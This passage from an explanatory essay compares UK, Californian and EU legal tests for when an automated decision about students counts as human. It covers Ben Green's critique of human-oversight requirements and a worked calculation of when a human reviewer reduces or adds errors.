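Article 22 does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that count a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act also lets ministers make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

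The phrase "in the taking of the decision" matters for cases like the 2020 grades. Teachers supplied the rankings but had no part in turning them into grades, so on a natural reading their work would not have been enough to make the grades a human decision.

Britain has tightened its definition of a human decision while relaxing its restrictions on automated ones. The general prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them make their case, and gives them human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British university could therefore admit that it automates a decision and offer these safeguards, which might be more honest than having a registrar glance at every file.

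The Act doesn't specify what makes involvement meaningful, but the ICO had already addressed this in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Under that guidance, reviewers should play an active part and not just routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

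California's privacy regulator includes a similar test in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses have to follow from January 2027. For a human to count as involved, she must:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
2. review and analyse that output along with any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

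The tutor with 300 ratings would fail the second part because she has no chance to analyse them. A registrar who could reject any score but never opened the student's file would also fail it.

The rules cover admissions, suspension, expulsion and credentials such as degrees, but not grades on single assignments or dropout alerts. They apply only to businesses above a certain size, so they exclude the state's public universities.

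An earlier draft of California's rules would have included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that the person uses as a key factor. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. California thus moved in the opposite direction from the SCHUFA judgment. If an official there reads an applicant's whole file and still gives a score great weight, the rules don't apply, while in the EU the score might itself count as the decision.

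### Green's objection

All of these tests are based on the assumption that a person with knowledge and authority can catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

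Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these. People often defer to algorithms, even when the algorithms are wrong. When they override one, they frequently make the decision worse or less fair. Explanations and training have not reliably solved either problem. His second and more serious charge is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives people false confidence in faulty systems. Agencies can then justify adopting a bad algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails.

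A simple calculation shows why adding a reviewer can do harm. Suppose software makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer reverses a share d of the wrong decisions and a share f of the right ones. The share that is wrong after her review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f,

so she improves the results only if

d/f > (1 − e)/e.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, so the error rate e is 5 per cent. A reviewer who reverses 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and 4 per cent of the right ones corrects 20 mistakes and creates 38 new ones, which leaves 68 wrong decisions. She is ten times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, but to reduce the number of wrong decisions she would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

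The same reviewer does much better with complaints. Suppose 100 students contest their results and 40 are right. She corrects 16 of the 40 mistakes and wrongly reverses two or three of the 60 correct results, leaving about 26 wrong. To reduce the number of errors, she now needs to be only one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. This is a reason to prefer a right to contest decisions over a duty to glance at every one, though that right helps only students who know something is wrong and are willing to complain.

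Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that justification, which would need democratic approval before the system went into use. For exam proctoring, a university would have to show that its staff reliably catch false flags in the time they have. Judging by ProctorU's figures, many institutions would probably have struggled to show that staff opened the flags at all.

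Public review would be slow for a small school that wants to buy one program, and it might not catch a bad one. Most people who answered Ofqual's consultation in 2020 supported the aims of its model, but they hadn't seen the precise formula. Green's proposal would require much fuller disclosure. The burden would also be smaller if a company tested human oversight of its product once and every school with working conditions like those in the test could use the results.

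### Whether oversight can be designed and tested

Some researchers reply that Green's evidence shows how badly institutions have designed oversight, and that institutions can design it better. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, enough control over her own attention and actions, and intentions that fit the role. A tired reviewer fails the third condition even if she meets the first two, and a reviewer whose employer rewards her for clearing cases quickly may fail the fourth.

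Institutions can also measure whether oversight works. To estimate d and f, a university could mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, make the software's output deliberately wrong in some of them, and record how often she reverses the wrong outputs and the correct ones. It could then test whether changes to the arrangement improve these figures, such as hiding the software's score until she has formed her own view. If no affordable arrangement passes, the university would have a good reason not to use the software for that decision.

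Green, like his critics, would allow human oversight that institutions have shown to work. They disagree mainly about how often oversight will meet that test. His objection is strongest against Article 22 and the Californian rules, because enough human involvement takes a decision outside their scope. It has less force against the AI Act, which requires good data, documentation and risk management even where a person checks every result. But Article 14 of the Act sets no minimum for how many mistakes an overseer must catch, and a provider could give the overseer a clear display and a stop button without knowing whether she uses them well.

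The table shows what EU law requires under each of the four relations, treating each relation as a description of who judges the student and carries out the result. The AI Act column applies only to systems with one of the four education uses listed in the Act.

| Relation | GDPR | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-performed | Ordinary duties to use data fairly; Article 22 doesn't apply | Nothing, if no AI contributes | The school or university |
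| 2. Shared | Article 22 can apply if staff draw strongly on a score | High-risk duties, unless the software's part is exempt and it doesn't profile | The provider for design and for claiming an exemption; the deployer for use; a company that supplies a score may have to explain it |
| 3. Supervised | Article 22 can apply if the supervision is only nominal | A system that people can understand, override and stop; overseers with training, authority and support | The provider for the system; the deployer for the overseers |
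| 4. Automated | Prohibited for significant decisions without a contract, law or explicit consent; then human intervention, a chance to contest and an explanation | The same duties as for supervised systems, so someone must still be able to step in | The body in charge of the data under the GDPR; the provider and deployer under the AI Act |
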